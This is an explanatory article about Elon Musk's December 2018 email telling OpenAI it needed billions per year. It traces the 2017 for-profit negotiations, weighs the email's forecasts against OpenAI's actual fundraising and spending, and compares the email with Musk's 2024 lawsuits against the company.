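# Elon Musk's December 2018 funding email to OpenAI and his 2024 lawsuits against it

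## What did Musk tell OpenAI in December 2018, and why?

On 26 December 2018, Elon Musk sent OpenAI's leaders a short email saying the artificial intelligence laboratory needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He had co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, given it tens of millions of dollars and co-chaired its board until February 2018. In 2024 he sued it twice, accusing its leaders of betraying the nonprofit purpose he had paid for. OpenAI published the email in response to the first suit, as evidence that Musk had known its costs would far exceed donations.

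Musk addressed the email to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer. He copied Sam Altman, who had chaired the board alongside him, and Shivon Zilis, his liaison with the lab. The subject line was "I feel I should reiterate". He wrote that unless OpenAI's execution and resources both changed dramatically, its probability of "being relevant to DeepMind/Google" was 0%, "Not 1%", and that several hundred million dollars would not be enough. He lamented that humanity's future was in the hands of one man at Google, linked to a newspaper article about that man's work, and added that Google was doing much more than that. He said OpenAI reminded him of Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX and run by someone too vain to notice, but he ended by saying he hoped he was wrong.

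The email became public in stages. On 5 March 2024, five days after Musk first sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted the lines about money in a post titled *OpenAI and Elon Musk* and attached a redacted copy. On 13 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published the email again in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, after other correspondence going back to 2015, but still omitted the name of the man at Google. The name appears in a copy from the trial documents, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. In it, Musk writes that the future is in the hands of "Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google's DeepMind, and links to a New York Times article on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing program. The Tech Emails Files, an online archive of corporate emails from court records, has the same wording.

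OpenAI's posts mix letters from the time with commentary the company wrote in 2024 and 2026, when it was a defendant, and OpenAI chose which letters to publish. The letters are better evidence of what Musk thought than the commentary, where OpenAI in a few places claims more than the letters show.

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. OpenAI was largely a response to that purchase. According to Fortune (2026), Musk and Altman founded the lab after weeks of discussing their fear that profit-seeking giants, above all Google, would end up controlling AI. Musk told the jury in 2026 that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to a company with "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported.

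Musk thought about the rivalry in terms of money from the start. When Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million in 2015, he told them the figure would sound hopeless, urged them to announce $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever others did not. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, together roughly a seventh of the announced sum. Fortune puts Musk's share at $38 million or more. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that the same year he told a colleague at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up and that making it a nonprofit might have been a mistake.

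### The price of compute

A change in how AI research worked turned this worry into a figure. Sutskever explained the change to Musk in an email of 12 June 2017. In the past, he wrote, a large cluster of machines let a lab run more experiments but did little to speed up any one big experiment, so a university group could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to use hundreds of processors together to run a single experiment a hundred times larger than one machine could handle in similar time. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. He wrote that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips on which researchers train neural networks, within a month or two. Musk answered the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to stop a lack of computing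 power from holding them back.

A month later, on 12 July, Sutskever estimated the costs. He argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers can't keep a longer experiment in their heads well enough to improve on it. Hardware speed therefore limited what anyone could discover. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million for equipment and another $5–6 million to run over the next year. After that, hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year. But he thought OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people across most kinds of work, with less than $10 billion of hardware.

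He also guessed that Google Brain, an AI group inside Google separate from DeepMind, had around 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. By that guess, even the expansion he was asking for would have left OpenAI with a twentieth as many GPUs as Google Brain already had.

The "billions per year immediately" in Musk's later email went well beyond anything Sutskever and Brockman had asked him for in the letters from 2017. Sutskever's $10 billion was a total for the whole project. In private notes of 6 November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman put the lab's needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million and wrote that more money would not make it move faster at that point. In its post of March 2024, OpenAI wrote that everyone understood in 2017 that the mission required billions of dollars *per year*. That may be a fair reading of where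 exponential growth was heading, but nobody put it that way in the 2017 letters.

### The for-profit talks of 2017

Donations on this scale looked unlikely, and in the summer of 2017 the four men began to discuss a company. On 13 July Brockman texted Zilis after meeting Musk, who had told him that a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article on China's AI plans as perhaps "another reason to change course", and Brockman replied with a sequence: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit making both AI and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one matches in the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

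Notes of a September call, which OpenAI also released in 2026, show most clearly what Musk had in mind. He wanted to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that would legally be a C-corp (an ordinary company) or a B-corp (here, a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit). The nonprofit would survive "in some form". On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also describes the registration.

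The founders had little trouble with the idea of a for-profit, but they fell out over who would run it. In late August Zilis sent Musk a list of what Brockman and Sutskever still wanted settled. They would not accept any arrangement that left one person with absolute control of AGI, and they wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start, because the data centre alone would cost $100 million. Musk found this "very annoying" and suggested they go and start a company. Texts between Zilis and Brockman on 4 September describe him as "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60% of the equity.

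Musk was more measured in his own email of 13 September. As the dominant investor in the first round, he would appoint four directors, against three for Sutskever, Brockman and Altman, and would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. The board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members. At 16 he would have a quarter of the influence, the least he said he was comfortable with. In its first post, OpenAI summarised the demand as majority equity, initial board control and the post of chief executive, which fits the email, but by December 2024 it was writing "absolute control" instead.

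The phrase "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" comes from an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Sutskever and Brockman sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017. They were warning that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to such control, not reporting terms he had stated. They wrote that Musk had told them he did not want that control, but had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They argued that once the company was close to AGI, no founder's threat to leave would restrain him. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship by Hassabis, and thought it foolish to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

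Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would give no more money until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. Altman wrote back that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. OpenAI says that Musk did withhold funds during the talks and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries in the meantime.

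The nonprofit then had to raise the money itself, and Musk did not believe it could. According to Brockman's notes from November, Musk said that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash, that the other famous people listed on OpenAI's website had given nothing, and that donors who saw a target of $10 billion would "run to the hills". He said he could raise a billion for Tesla in a week. But he told Brockman to try anyway, and said he was happy to give donors any fancy title they liked and to accept a lesser one himself.

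### "Certain failure" and the Tesla proposal

Over the winter the founders considered raising the $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. OpenAI now says that Musk agreed to this in mid-January 2018 and told them they had solved the funding problem. By 31 January he opposed it, writing that a token sale would make OpenAI and everyone connected with it lose their credibility.

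Musk wrote that email in response to a chart from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla. The chart counted papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called it an imperfect measure, since not every company cares about publishing. Musk forwarded it to OpenAI's leaders within the hour, writing that the lab was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, and pointed to Dota as one of only two major demonstrations of working AI systems in five years. He also reported from his fundraising that people were willing to donate and that there was a "very large appetite" to invest.

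The paper count was weak evidence that OpenAI was certain to fail. Karpathy made a much better case late that night in an email to Musk about budgets. DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and might now be half a billion a year. Google's parent, Alphabet, could easily afford that with a net income of around $20 billion. Karpathy thought that progress in AI came mainly from compute, data and infrastructure, and that a rival could copy any published algorithm almost at once. Because OpenAI did its research in the open and could not match Google's scale, it might simply be working for Google "for free". He thought that becoming a for-profit would bring in investment, but that building a product would take years and distract the researchers, and investors might push in the wrong direction. The most promising option he saw was to attach OpenAI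 to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla finish self-driving cars within two or three years, and the sales would pay for AI research. He had also considered partnerships with other large companies, such as Apple and Amazon, but expected them to fail because the cultures would not fit.

Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February. He wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that Tesla was the only path that could "hold a candle to Google". Even then, he thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, though not zero.

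In the timeline of its December 2024 post, OpenAI says Musk declared failure certain "unless we merged into Tesla". His email of 31 January set no such condition. It named two possible paths, a major expansion of OpenAI through donations and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". He narrowed the choice to Tesla about fourteen hours later, after reading what Karpathy had written. By then he had most of the reasoning for his December email, since if Tesla was the only path with a chance above zero, OpenAI had no chance without it.

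Musk made the Blue Origin comparison the same day, in a reply about possible board members quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk said Gabe Newell gets 'two thumbs up from me'*. He wrote that OpenAI must lure key people away from Google and DeepMind in significant numbers or "assume failure", and that OpenAI felt to him like Bezos's company, which had no idea how far behind it was. This probably explains the word "execution" in his later email, since he thought OpenAI was short of talent as well as cash.

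OpenAI says its staff did not want to work for Tesla, and Musk left. At a farewell meeting on 20 February 2018, according to an account OpenAI published almost seven years later, he encouraged the team to follow whatever path it saw to raising billions per year and announced that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. The public explanation was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work (Fortune, 2022). The two accounts are compatible, and an email from Musk supports OpenAI's fuller account. *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up* (Lawler, 2026) describes the email, a trial exhibit in which Musk told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve and a donor to OpenAI, that he had lost confidence in the lab's ability to compete with Google and DeepMind.

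### Altman's update of 17 December

Musk stayed in touch after he left. During 2018 Altman worked on a way to take investors' money while limiting their returns, and sent Musk a term sheet for it. On 17 December Altman emailed him a progress report. OpenAI was planning a last Dota tournament and new demonstrations with a robot hand. It was also advancing quickly on language, and Altman hoped to have short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the next year. He was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, in addition to its own data centres. He was also happy to talk about fundraising, preferably not by email, though he said the lab had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth".

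Five minutes later Musk replied, "Sounds good", and offered to meet in San Francisco on Wednesday evening.

OpenAI quotes those two words directly after mentioning the Microsoft deal and the offer to discuss fundraising, so a reader could easily think Musk was approving both. The words are slight evidence that he was. But Altman had described a change of computing supplier without mentioning any investment by Microsoft, and Musk's next line was about when to meet, so he may only have been accepting the invitation. Musk clearly did not oppose all dealings with Microsoft. In 2016 he objected to a draft contract that required OpenAI to promote Microsoft's cloud, then accepted a version without that clause.

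Altman's reassurance about cash is the part of the update that conflicts most with what Musk wrote nine days later. Altman presented it as good news that OpenAI could grow aggressively for two years on the money it had, but a lab that could do so was not spending anything like billions a year. Musk evidently did not think the December email had settled the matter. PC Gamer places another message from him a few days afterwards, in which he told OpenAI's leaders that they were no serious counterweight to Google and would only fall further behind. He was surprised that they could not see it. He wrote that one should always overestimate competitors, and that OpenAI's leaders were "doing the opposite".

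## Was Musk right about the money OpenAI needed?

Musk made four claims in the email that can be judged separately: that without dramatic change OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering beside Google, that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately, and that the future was in Hassabis's hands.

### The 0% forecast

Musk's 0% forecast was conditional on OpenAI carrying on much as before, and within months it no longer did. In March 2019 OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, which could take investors' money, and that July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page of the charity's tax filings, lists total expenses of $51.5 million for 2018, the year of the email, so Microsoft's commitment was nearly twenty times that year's spending. OpenAI's later success therefore doesn't test the forecast. The word "dramatic"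 is also vague enough that a defender of Musk could credit almost any success to a dramatic change.

Without that change OpenAI would probably have done badly. At the end of 2018 the nonprofit had $25.9 million in assets, about six months of spending at that year's rate, and only $2.2 million after subtracting what it owed. When Altman told Musk on 17 December that OpenAI had enough for about two years, he was presumably counting pledges or investors' money that had not yet arrived. The nonprofit could still do good research on this scale. In February 2019, a month before announcing the company, it unveiled GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing paragraphs. But donors gave it $49.9 million in 2018 and $33.6 million in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI expected to spend more than $400 million on computing and data alone. Musk could reasonably have put OpenAI's chances very low, but not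 at zero.

Scoring rules put a number on the difference. Under the Brier rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Suppose OpenAI had stayed as it was, and had then either become relevant or not:

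| Forecast | Brier penalty if relevant | Brier penalty if not | Log penalty if relevant | Log penalty if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

If Musk's forecast of "0%, not 1%" was wrong, the Brier rule penalizes it only slightly more than a forecast of 1%. The logarithmic rule gives it an infinite penalty, so his average score could never recover, however good his later forecasts were. If OpenAI failed, saying 0% instead of 1% would improve his logarithmic score by only a hundredth of a point.

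The logarithmic rule is this harsh because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. By contrast, a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, rises to about 50% after evidence that is 100 times more likely if OpenAI will succeed than if it won't. Musk probably meant the number as emphasis, though he knew the difference between zero and a small chance. In February 2018 he had called Tesla's chance against Google small but not zero. Neither penalty applies to him because OpenAI did change.

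### What OpenAI raised and spent before ChatGPT

Musk had some reason to doubt that anyone would supply billions. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit and found that Microsoft turned down Altman's 2017 request for the computing power to tackle the full game of Dota 2 because it would have cost too much. In early 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

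By June 2019 Scott was arguing for an investment in OpenAI. He had looked into how far Google was ahead of Microsoft in training models and "got very, very worried". He and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches. So Microsoft funded OpenAI in large part because of Google's lead, which Musk had seen as the reason OpenAI was finished.

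Microsoft made the first of its three investments in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion with an option on a second billion. That $1 billion made up 85% of what the capped-profit company's partners had contributed, which implies about $175 million from everyone else. Khosla Ventures, an early backer, invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and its founder, Vinod Khosla, apologized to his own investors in a letter for how foolhardy it looked, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2021 Microsoft committed up to $2 billion more, which stayed secret until January 2023. That month it announced the third investment, which Bass (2023) reported as $10 billion and Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, described as "as much as" $10 billion. The three investments total about $13 billion, which is also the figure in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI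 Investment* (2026).

| Year | Money committed | Reported spending | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft, about $175 million from other investors | No company-wide figure | GPT-2 |
| 2020 | No new Microsoft investment | No company-wide figure | GPT-3, a much larger language model |
| 2021 | Up to $2 billion from Microsoft | Loss of about $270 million | Codex, which writes computer code |
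| 2022 | No new Microsoft investment | Costs of about $545 million | ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Up to $10 billion from Microsoft | No company-wide figure | GPT-4 |

Microsoft was to pay the $10 billion over several years, and OpenAI was to spend a large part of it on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The 2019 deal had already given Microsoft the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote at the time that the real money would come from Azure revenue. The split between cash and cloud credit is unclear for all three investments. This has limited bearing on Musk's claim, because OpenAI wanted the money mainly for computing, which credit buys as well as cash does. OpenAI's actual spending is a better test of the claim than the size of Microsoft's commitments.

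The best evidence on spending is a set of documents that Kahn obtained. For 2022, OpenAI projected costs of $416.45 million for computing and data, $89.31 million for staff and $38.75 million for everything else. Kahn calls the sum, $544.5 million, the net loss before employee stock options, but that can't be quite right because OpenAI also expected just under $30 million in revenue. *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* (Taylor, 2023) gives a loss of about $540 million on revenue of $28 million, which would put costs nearer $570 million. Either way, OpenAI spent a little over half a billion dollars in the year it released ChatGPT. That money also paid for much of GPT-4, which was already in beta testing in January 2023.

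Whether several hundred million dollars was enough depends on whether Musk meant a single round of funding or an annual budget. His wording ("raising several hundred million") best fits a single round, and on that reading he was right. The Decoder's *OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022 developing ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) reported that the 2022 loss was twice that of 2021, so the two years together cost at least $800 million. A lab that raised several hundred million in 2018 and nothing afterwards would have run out of money before ChatGPT. As an annual budget, several hundred million was enough. If OpenAI spent no more in 2019 and 2020 than in 2021, it spent roughly $1.4 billion in the four years to the end of 2022, or about $340 million a year.

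Musk was therefore wrong about the timing when he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". Sutskever had come closer in a July 2017 letter, included in the collection OpenAI published. He wrote that funding needs would grow "lockstep with increased magnitude of results". This is roughly what happened. Microsoft's first investment came after GPT-2, its second after GPT-3, and its third after ChatGPT, although talks on the third had begun the summer before. Altman had told employees that they needed $100 million of revenue in 2022 to justify that third investment. OpenAI fell far short, but by the time Microsoft announced the investment, ChatGPT was on its way to 100 million users.

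Musk's hurry makes more sense given what OpenAI's leaders were telling him. In the same letter, Sutskever wrote that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". Anyone who believed this would have thought OpenAI had until about 2021 to match Google's computing power. Brockman's timeline was also too short. In January 2018 he wanted 900 employees by the end of 2020, but OpenAI had only around 300 when ChatGPT became popular.

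A better defence of Musk's figure is that OpenAI's costs understate the resources behind it. OpenAI rented its computers, while Microsoft paid to build them, including clusters that Microsoft believed were the most powerful in the world for AI. A lab without such a partner might have had to raise far more money up front. This narrows the gap between Musk's figure and OpenAI's costs but probably doesn't close it. Microsoft's commitments before ChatGPT came to about $3 billion over more than three years, which is less than $1 billion a year even if OpenAI drew every dollar.

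### From billions to tens of billions

Altman soon thought OpenAI needed money on a similar scale to what Musk had suggested. In October 2019 he told a conference that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). The charity United Way says it raises $4.6 billion every year. On 1 October 2020 Altman wrote that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind" without "many billions of dollars" (quoted in Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *Steve Jobs and hiring*). This is very close to Musk's view, and Musk had also used the phrase "hold a candle" when he proposed Tesla.

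Altman's reference to "many billions" supports Musk's view that OpenAI would need much more money, as well as his rough estimate of the amount. It is weaker support for how soon Musk said OpenAI would need it, since the figure could be a total spread over a decade, and Altman wrote it after OpenAI had built GPT-3 with much less. Altman also had a reason to stress the cost, because within months he was negotiating Microsoft's second investment.

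OpenAI's annual spending did reach billions of dollars. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* first reported leaked accounts that put total costs at more than $12 billion in 2024. Fortune (2026) gives costs of $12.48 billion against revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024, and $34 billion against $13.07 billion for 2025. No total for 2023 is public, but if spending grew at a constant rate from 2022 to 2024, it was about $2.6 billion that year. This is only a rough guess, but if it is about right, OpenAI began spending billions a year in 2023, more than four years after Musk said it needed billions a year immediately.

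Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). The 2017 figure looks too high for computing alone, since the nonprofit reported total expenses of $28.7 million that year, about half of which was pay. OpenAI's expected computing spending for 2026 alone was five times what Sutskever had estimated in 2017 for all the hardware AGI would need. Musk's estimate of the eventual cost was also too low, but it was much closer than Sutskever's.

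But some of this $50 billion has little to do with the claim in Musk's email, which was about what OpenAI would need to compete with DeepMind as a research lab. By June 2026 ChatGPT had a billion monthly users, and serving them takes a great deal of computing that OpenAI would not need for research. Altman called the cost of running the chatbot "eye-watering" in December 2022, days after its release.

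### OpenAI and Google in late 2026

OpenAI is now clearly relevant beside Google. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" after ChatGPT came out. Three years later, at the end of 2025, OpenAI declared its own in response to Google's Gemini model, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). OpenAI has stayed at the front of research since then. In late 2026 it published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, though other researchers dispute its claim to the credit.

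Musk's remark that the future was in Hassabis's hands was more a lament than a forecast, but it wrongly implied that no one else would matter. He had overestimated DeepMind before. In February 2016 he guessed that its chance of creating a "deep mind", apparently meaning human-level AI, would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He was right that Hassabis would remain a formidable competitor. But OpenAI released a mass-market chatbot first, and the leading labs now also include Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded.

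Musk's worry about money has held up better than his worry about Hassabis. OpenAI can raise money, and Deutscher (2026) described the latest round in November in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Its sales are also growing quickly, by nearly 50% according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But its costs are growing too. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Cash burn is what a company pays out beyond what it takes in, so investors or lenders have to cover it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic. Google can pay for much of its AI with profits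 from its other businesses, and Axios found that it relies less on debt for this than the other big cloud companies do. Karpathy pointed to this advantage in January 2018, when Alphabet's annual profit was less than half of what OpenAI now expects to burn in a year.

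## Does the email contradict the lawsuits of 2024?

The email mostly doesn't contradict the lawsuits. In it, Musk wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year, and he didn't deny this in either lawsuit. His first complaint accepted the for-profit company that OpenAI created in 2019, although people often say he sued OpenAI for becoming a for-profit. That would be odd from someone who had told it to raise so much money. His second complaint is harder to reconcile with his earlier writing, but mostly because of his letters from 2017 and early 2018.

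### The complaint of February 2024

Musk based his first *Complaint* (2024), filed in San Francisco Superior Court, on what he called the Founding Agreement. He alleged that he, Altman and Brockman agreed in 2015 that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity's benefit, not for a company maximising shareholders' profits. It would also be open-source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations".

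Musk pieced these terms together from emails and the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and did not produce a signed contract containing them. In June 2015 Altman had proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and Musk had answered, "Agree on all." The certificate commits the nonprofit to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which is looser than Musk's version of the promise because it leaves room for secrecy on grounds other than safety. In *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), a request to have the court manage the suit as a complex case, OpenAI's lawyers denied that any Founding Agreement existed. Fortune (2024) reported that they called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent".

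Musk dated the breach to 2023. He alleged that OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design secret for commercial reasons and charged people to use it. He also alleged that OpenAI had licensed GPT-4 exclusively to Microsoft even though it was already AGI, and had let Microsoft gain undue influence over the nonprofit's board.

Much of the case against the Microsoft licence depended on the claim that GPT-4 was AGI. In September 2020 OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which Musk did not treat as a breach. He noted that OpenAI had published a detailed paper on GPT-3, that the licence covered only technology short of AGI, and that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. GPT-4 therefore fell outside the licence only if it was AGI, and the board had never declared that it was.

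Musk argued that the board was no longer fit to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. It had fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and, Musk alleged, picked new directors himself with Microsoft's approval. Microsoft also got an observer's seat. Musk expected such a board to delay declaring AGI indefinitely, so he asked the court to do it. He offered only thin evidence, citing exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and a paper in which Microsoft researchers called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI. By OpenAI's own definition, an AGI must be highly autonomous and do most economically valuable work better than people can, and GPT-4 fell far short of that.

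*Sam Altman is 'perverting' OpenAI's mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit* (Chan, Beaty and O'Brien, 2024) described the suit as one over the betrayal of OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity rather than pursuing profits. This is accurate, but Musk was not suing over the creation of a for-profit company, as a reader could easily conclude. He wrote that the company announced in March 2019 was "initially established to facilitate and fund" the nonprofit's mission, and he counted it as part of a system of checks and balances that had collapsed in November 2023.

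Musk was not entirely consistent about this. He compared OpenAI to a rainforest charity that sets up a logging company, and warned that other start-ups would copy it by developing a product with tax-deductible donations and then moving it into a company. He estimated that donors get back about 50 cents in tax for every dollar, so investors who started this way would pay half price. They would save this money only if the donors later became shareholders, which Musk never did. He also asked for an order against using the nonprofit's assets for the financial benefit of Microsoft "or any other particular person or entity". Taken literally, that order would stop OpenAI from paying any investor, even under the 2019 rules.

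### The capped-profit company and Musk's reactions

Under those rules, investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Khosla Ventures, which invested $50 million, could have received up to $5 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable.

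The nonprofit's board controlled the company through a general partner that the nonprofit owned outright. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The term sheet opened with a warning that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. It advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

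Altman emailed Musk a draft of the announcement on 6 March 2019, five days before OpenAI published it. According to OpenAI, Musk's only feedback was to ask it to state clearly that he had "no financial interest" in the for-profit company. OpenAI also says it offered him equity several times and he declined. By his own figures, Musk kept donating until 14 September 2020, but his donations fell from nearly $20 million in 2017 to about $3.5 million in each of the next two years.

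OpenAI can cite this as evidence that Musk accepted the for-profit company. Musk says he kept giving because Altman had promised, in that same draft, to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. Both may be right, since Musk could have accepted a for-profit company on the terms Altman described and still objected when OpenAI stopped keeping to them. We can infer little from his request itself except that he did not want people to think he was making money from the company.

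Musk reacted more strongly to the Microsoft licence. In the week OpenAI announced it, he wrote on Twitter that it seemed like "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". This is hard to reconcile with his first complaint, where he treated the licence as acceptable and dated Microsoft's takeover to 2023. OpenAI had also started closing its technology before GPT-4. It published a paper on GPT-3 but kept the model private and sold access to it.

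In October 2022 Musk texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion. He said he had provided almost all of its early funding and called this a "bait and switch". After asking Zilis for advice, Altman replied that he agreed it "feels bad" and again offered Musk equity. Altman said he had seen no other structure that would raise enough capital and still preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity". He added that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it, and that he had none himself. Musk suggested talking later that week.

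A $20 billion valuation didn't break the 2019 rules. It was about 20 times the valuation at which Khosla had invested, well short of the cap. The text could mean that Musk felt cheated because the company he had declined a stake in had become so valuable, or because he had never expected the rules to allow this much profit.

### The fraud case of August 2024

Musk withdrew the state suit in June 2024 and filed a new *Complaint* (2024) in federal court on 5 August. The state suit had described a promise that OpenAI kept until 2023, but the new complaint alleged that Altman and Brockman had never meant to keep it. It called the nonprofit the hook for Altman's "long con", designed to attract donors like Musk and scientists like Sutskever.

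The new complaint had 15 counts, up from five, and most of the additions concerned fraud or deception. Two of them came under RICO, a law that Congress passed to fight organised crime and that allows triple damages. Musk argued that the founders' emails to him amounted to wire fraud, in a pattern going back to March 2015.

Musk quoted, as proof of intent, an email in which Brockman hoped OpenAI would be "a neutral group" and said he thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk presented the email as practically an admission. It is weak evidence, because people can sincerely believe in a policy and also expect it to help with recruitment.

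Musk recast the 2019 company as the first step in the scheme. He alleged that Altman and Brockman created a "web" of for-profit affiliates, moved most of the nonprofit's staff into it, and then stopped publishing research because nobody would pay for something free. He noted that the nonprofit reported only $44,485 in revenue for 2022. He also listed deals between OpenAI and companies in which Altman had a stake, such as Reddit and the chip start-up Rain AI.

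Musk conceded that there was "little concern" in using a for-profit to raise money for a nonprofit. He wrote that the issue was "one of degree", and objected to the conflicts of interest and to what he called dozens of affiliates, 21 of which he sued. More than half of those 21 belonged to the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies, so their number is weak evidence of how OpenAI used the nonprofit's technology.

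In the state complaint, Musk asked for a ruling that GPT-4 fell outside Microsoft's licence, and he promised to give any damages to charity. He went further in the federal complaint, asking the court to void the licence altogether and to make the defendants hand over to him all profits and assets traceable to his contributions.

The evidence is most clearly against Musk on the events of 2017. He wrote in the federal complaint that Altman and Brockman approached him about converting to a for-profit and that he refused. He left out that he had sought control of the new company himself, and that Sutskever and Brockman had already objected to his bid when he told the others to remain a nonprofit or leave. The state complaint leaves out the same facts.

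Musk then revised the case twice. The *First Amended Complaint* (2024), from November, raised the number of counts to 26 and added Zilis and Musk's own AI company, xAI, as plaintiffs. (AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* mistakenly gives 26 as the original number.) The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) had 21 counts, including breach of charitable trust, the claim that those running a charity misused property meant for its purpose. Musk could win on that claim without proving that anyone had lied to him in 2015.

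### Comparing the email with the complaints

The question of contradiction is easier to settle one proposition at a time:

| Proposition | Email of December 2018 | State complaint | Federal complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI needs billions | Yes, every year and at once | Not disputed | Not disputed |
| A for-profit is an acceptable way to raise money | No view | Yes, as first set up in 2019 | Yes in principle, but OpenAI's was part of a fraud |
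| The nonprofit must stay in charge | No view | Yes | Yes |
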